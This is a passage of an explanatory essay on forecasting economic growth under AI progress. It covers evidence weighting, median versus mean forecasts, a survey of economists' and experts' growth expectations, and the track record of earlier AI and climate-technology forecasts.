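Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who chose a prior of 20% because growth has been slow shouldn't then lower it for the same reason. Successive slow years also aren't independent evidence, because a single cause, such as slow adoption, can hold growth down for a decade. Multiplying the chance by 0.7 every year would reduce it from 20% to under 1% in ten years, which would be reasonable only if each year's growth were independent evidence.

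Evidence for a transformation is weighed in the same way. If the recent improvement in AI's abilities is twice as likely when a transformation is coming as when it isn't, it doubles the odds from 0.175 to 0.35, and the chance of a transformation rises to 26%. A forecaster could defend a smaller factor by arguing that test scores overstate how much useful work AI can do, or a larger one by arguing that AI has begun to speed up research on AI. In this example, slow growth and rapid AI progress are compatible pieces of evidence with different weights.

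### One forecast, two averages

Someone who thinks a break is possible but unlikely can still expect the trend to continue. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a forecaster gives an 85% chance to growth of 1.8% a year and a 15% chance to growth of 10%. The median forecast is 1.8%, because more than half of the probability is there. The mean is

0.85 × 1.8% + 0.15 × 10% = 3.0%

Neither the median nor the mean describes the forecast well, because the median doesn't show the chance of a break and the mean is a growth rate the forecaster considers very unlikely.

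The gap widens when growth compounds. After 20 years the economy is 1.43 times its starting size in the slow case and 6.7 times in the fast one. The probability-weighted average is 2.2 times, equivalent to steady growth of 4.1% a year. More than two-fifths of that average comes from the fast case, which has a 15% chance.

A sceptic who says "expect 1.8% growth" and an optimist who says "take 10% growth seriously" may hold the same view. We could check by asking each for the probability that growth will exceed some level, such as 5%. We couldn't tell from a single forecast number or from the next few years of growth, since both people expect those years to be ordinary.

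### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked for this kind of detail in a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and most of them came from the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

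Each person forecast American economic growth both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The table shows the median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
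|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These figures are for total output, which had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years. The economists were slightly more optimistic than most official and private forecasters, eight of whom expected annual growth of 1.9% to 2.1% up to 2030. But no group's median forecast was close to explosive growth, even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

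The economists held this view even though, on average, they gave moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 a 61% chance, including 14% for the rapid scenario. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. The economists expected slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips to limit the effect on growth. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, those with the highest growth forecasts among all respondents tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

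The forecasters gave wide ranges around their medians. In the rapid scenario, economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and AI experts' ran from 2.3% to 9.3%. Some experts expected growth well above 10%. But a typical economist gave growth above 7% only a 10% chance, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks within five years. The economists' disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu, whose model allows growth above 30%, is about economics, so faster progress in AI alone would not settle it.

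Karger and colleagues also split the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 by source. Each person's own uncertainty accounted for about 84%, disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth for 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI would improve for only 0.3%. The last figure may be too low, because two people could imagine quite different AI abilities within the same scenario.

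The survey doesn't reliably show what economists as a whole think. Only about 3% of invited experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, and the results changed little. They also acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have kept forecasts too close to past rates. This matters most for the rapid scenario, where past growth is least likely to predict future growth.

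### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
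|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The same improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so they are better counted as one surprise. Using each group's average probability, the Bayes factor in favour of the specialists' view is then 24.6/9.7, or about 2.5. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a factor of about 65. The smaller factor is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more on AI's abilities, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

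Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 and 0.32 million. Both technologies require expensive physical plants, while the AI questions were about software. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the argument that AI could improve quickly while work in the physical world lags behind.

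Simple extrapolation did well in the tournament overall. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. These results support using the trend as the central forecast for the next few years. They are weaker evidence about the chance of a rare break, because a rule that never predicts one can score well for a long time before it fails badly.

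A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on questions that had been resolved and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It didn't test beliefs about growth this way, but the same problem probably applies to them.

If forecasters are underestimating AI again, the effect on their growth forecasts depends on their model of the economy. The economists expect 3.5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, so doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% would raise their average forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points. For someone who expects 30% growth from the same technology, the same change would raise the forecast by about four points.
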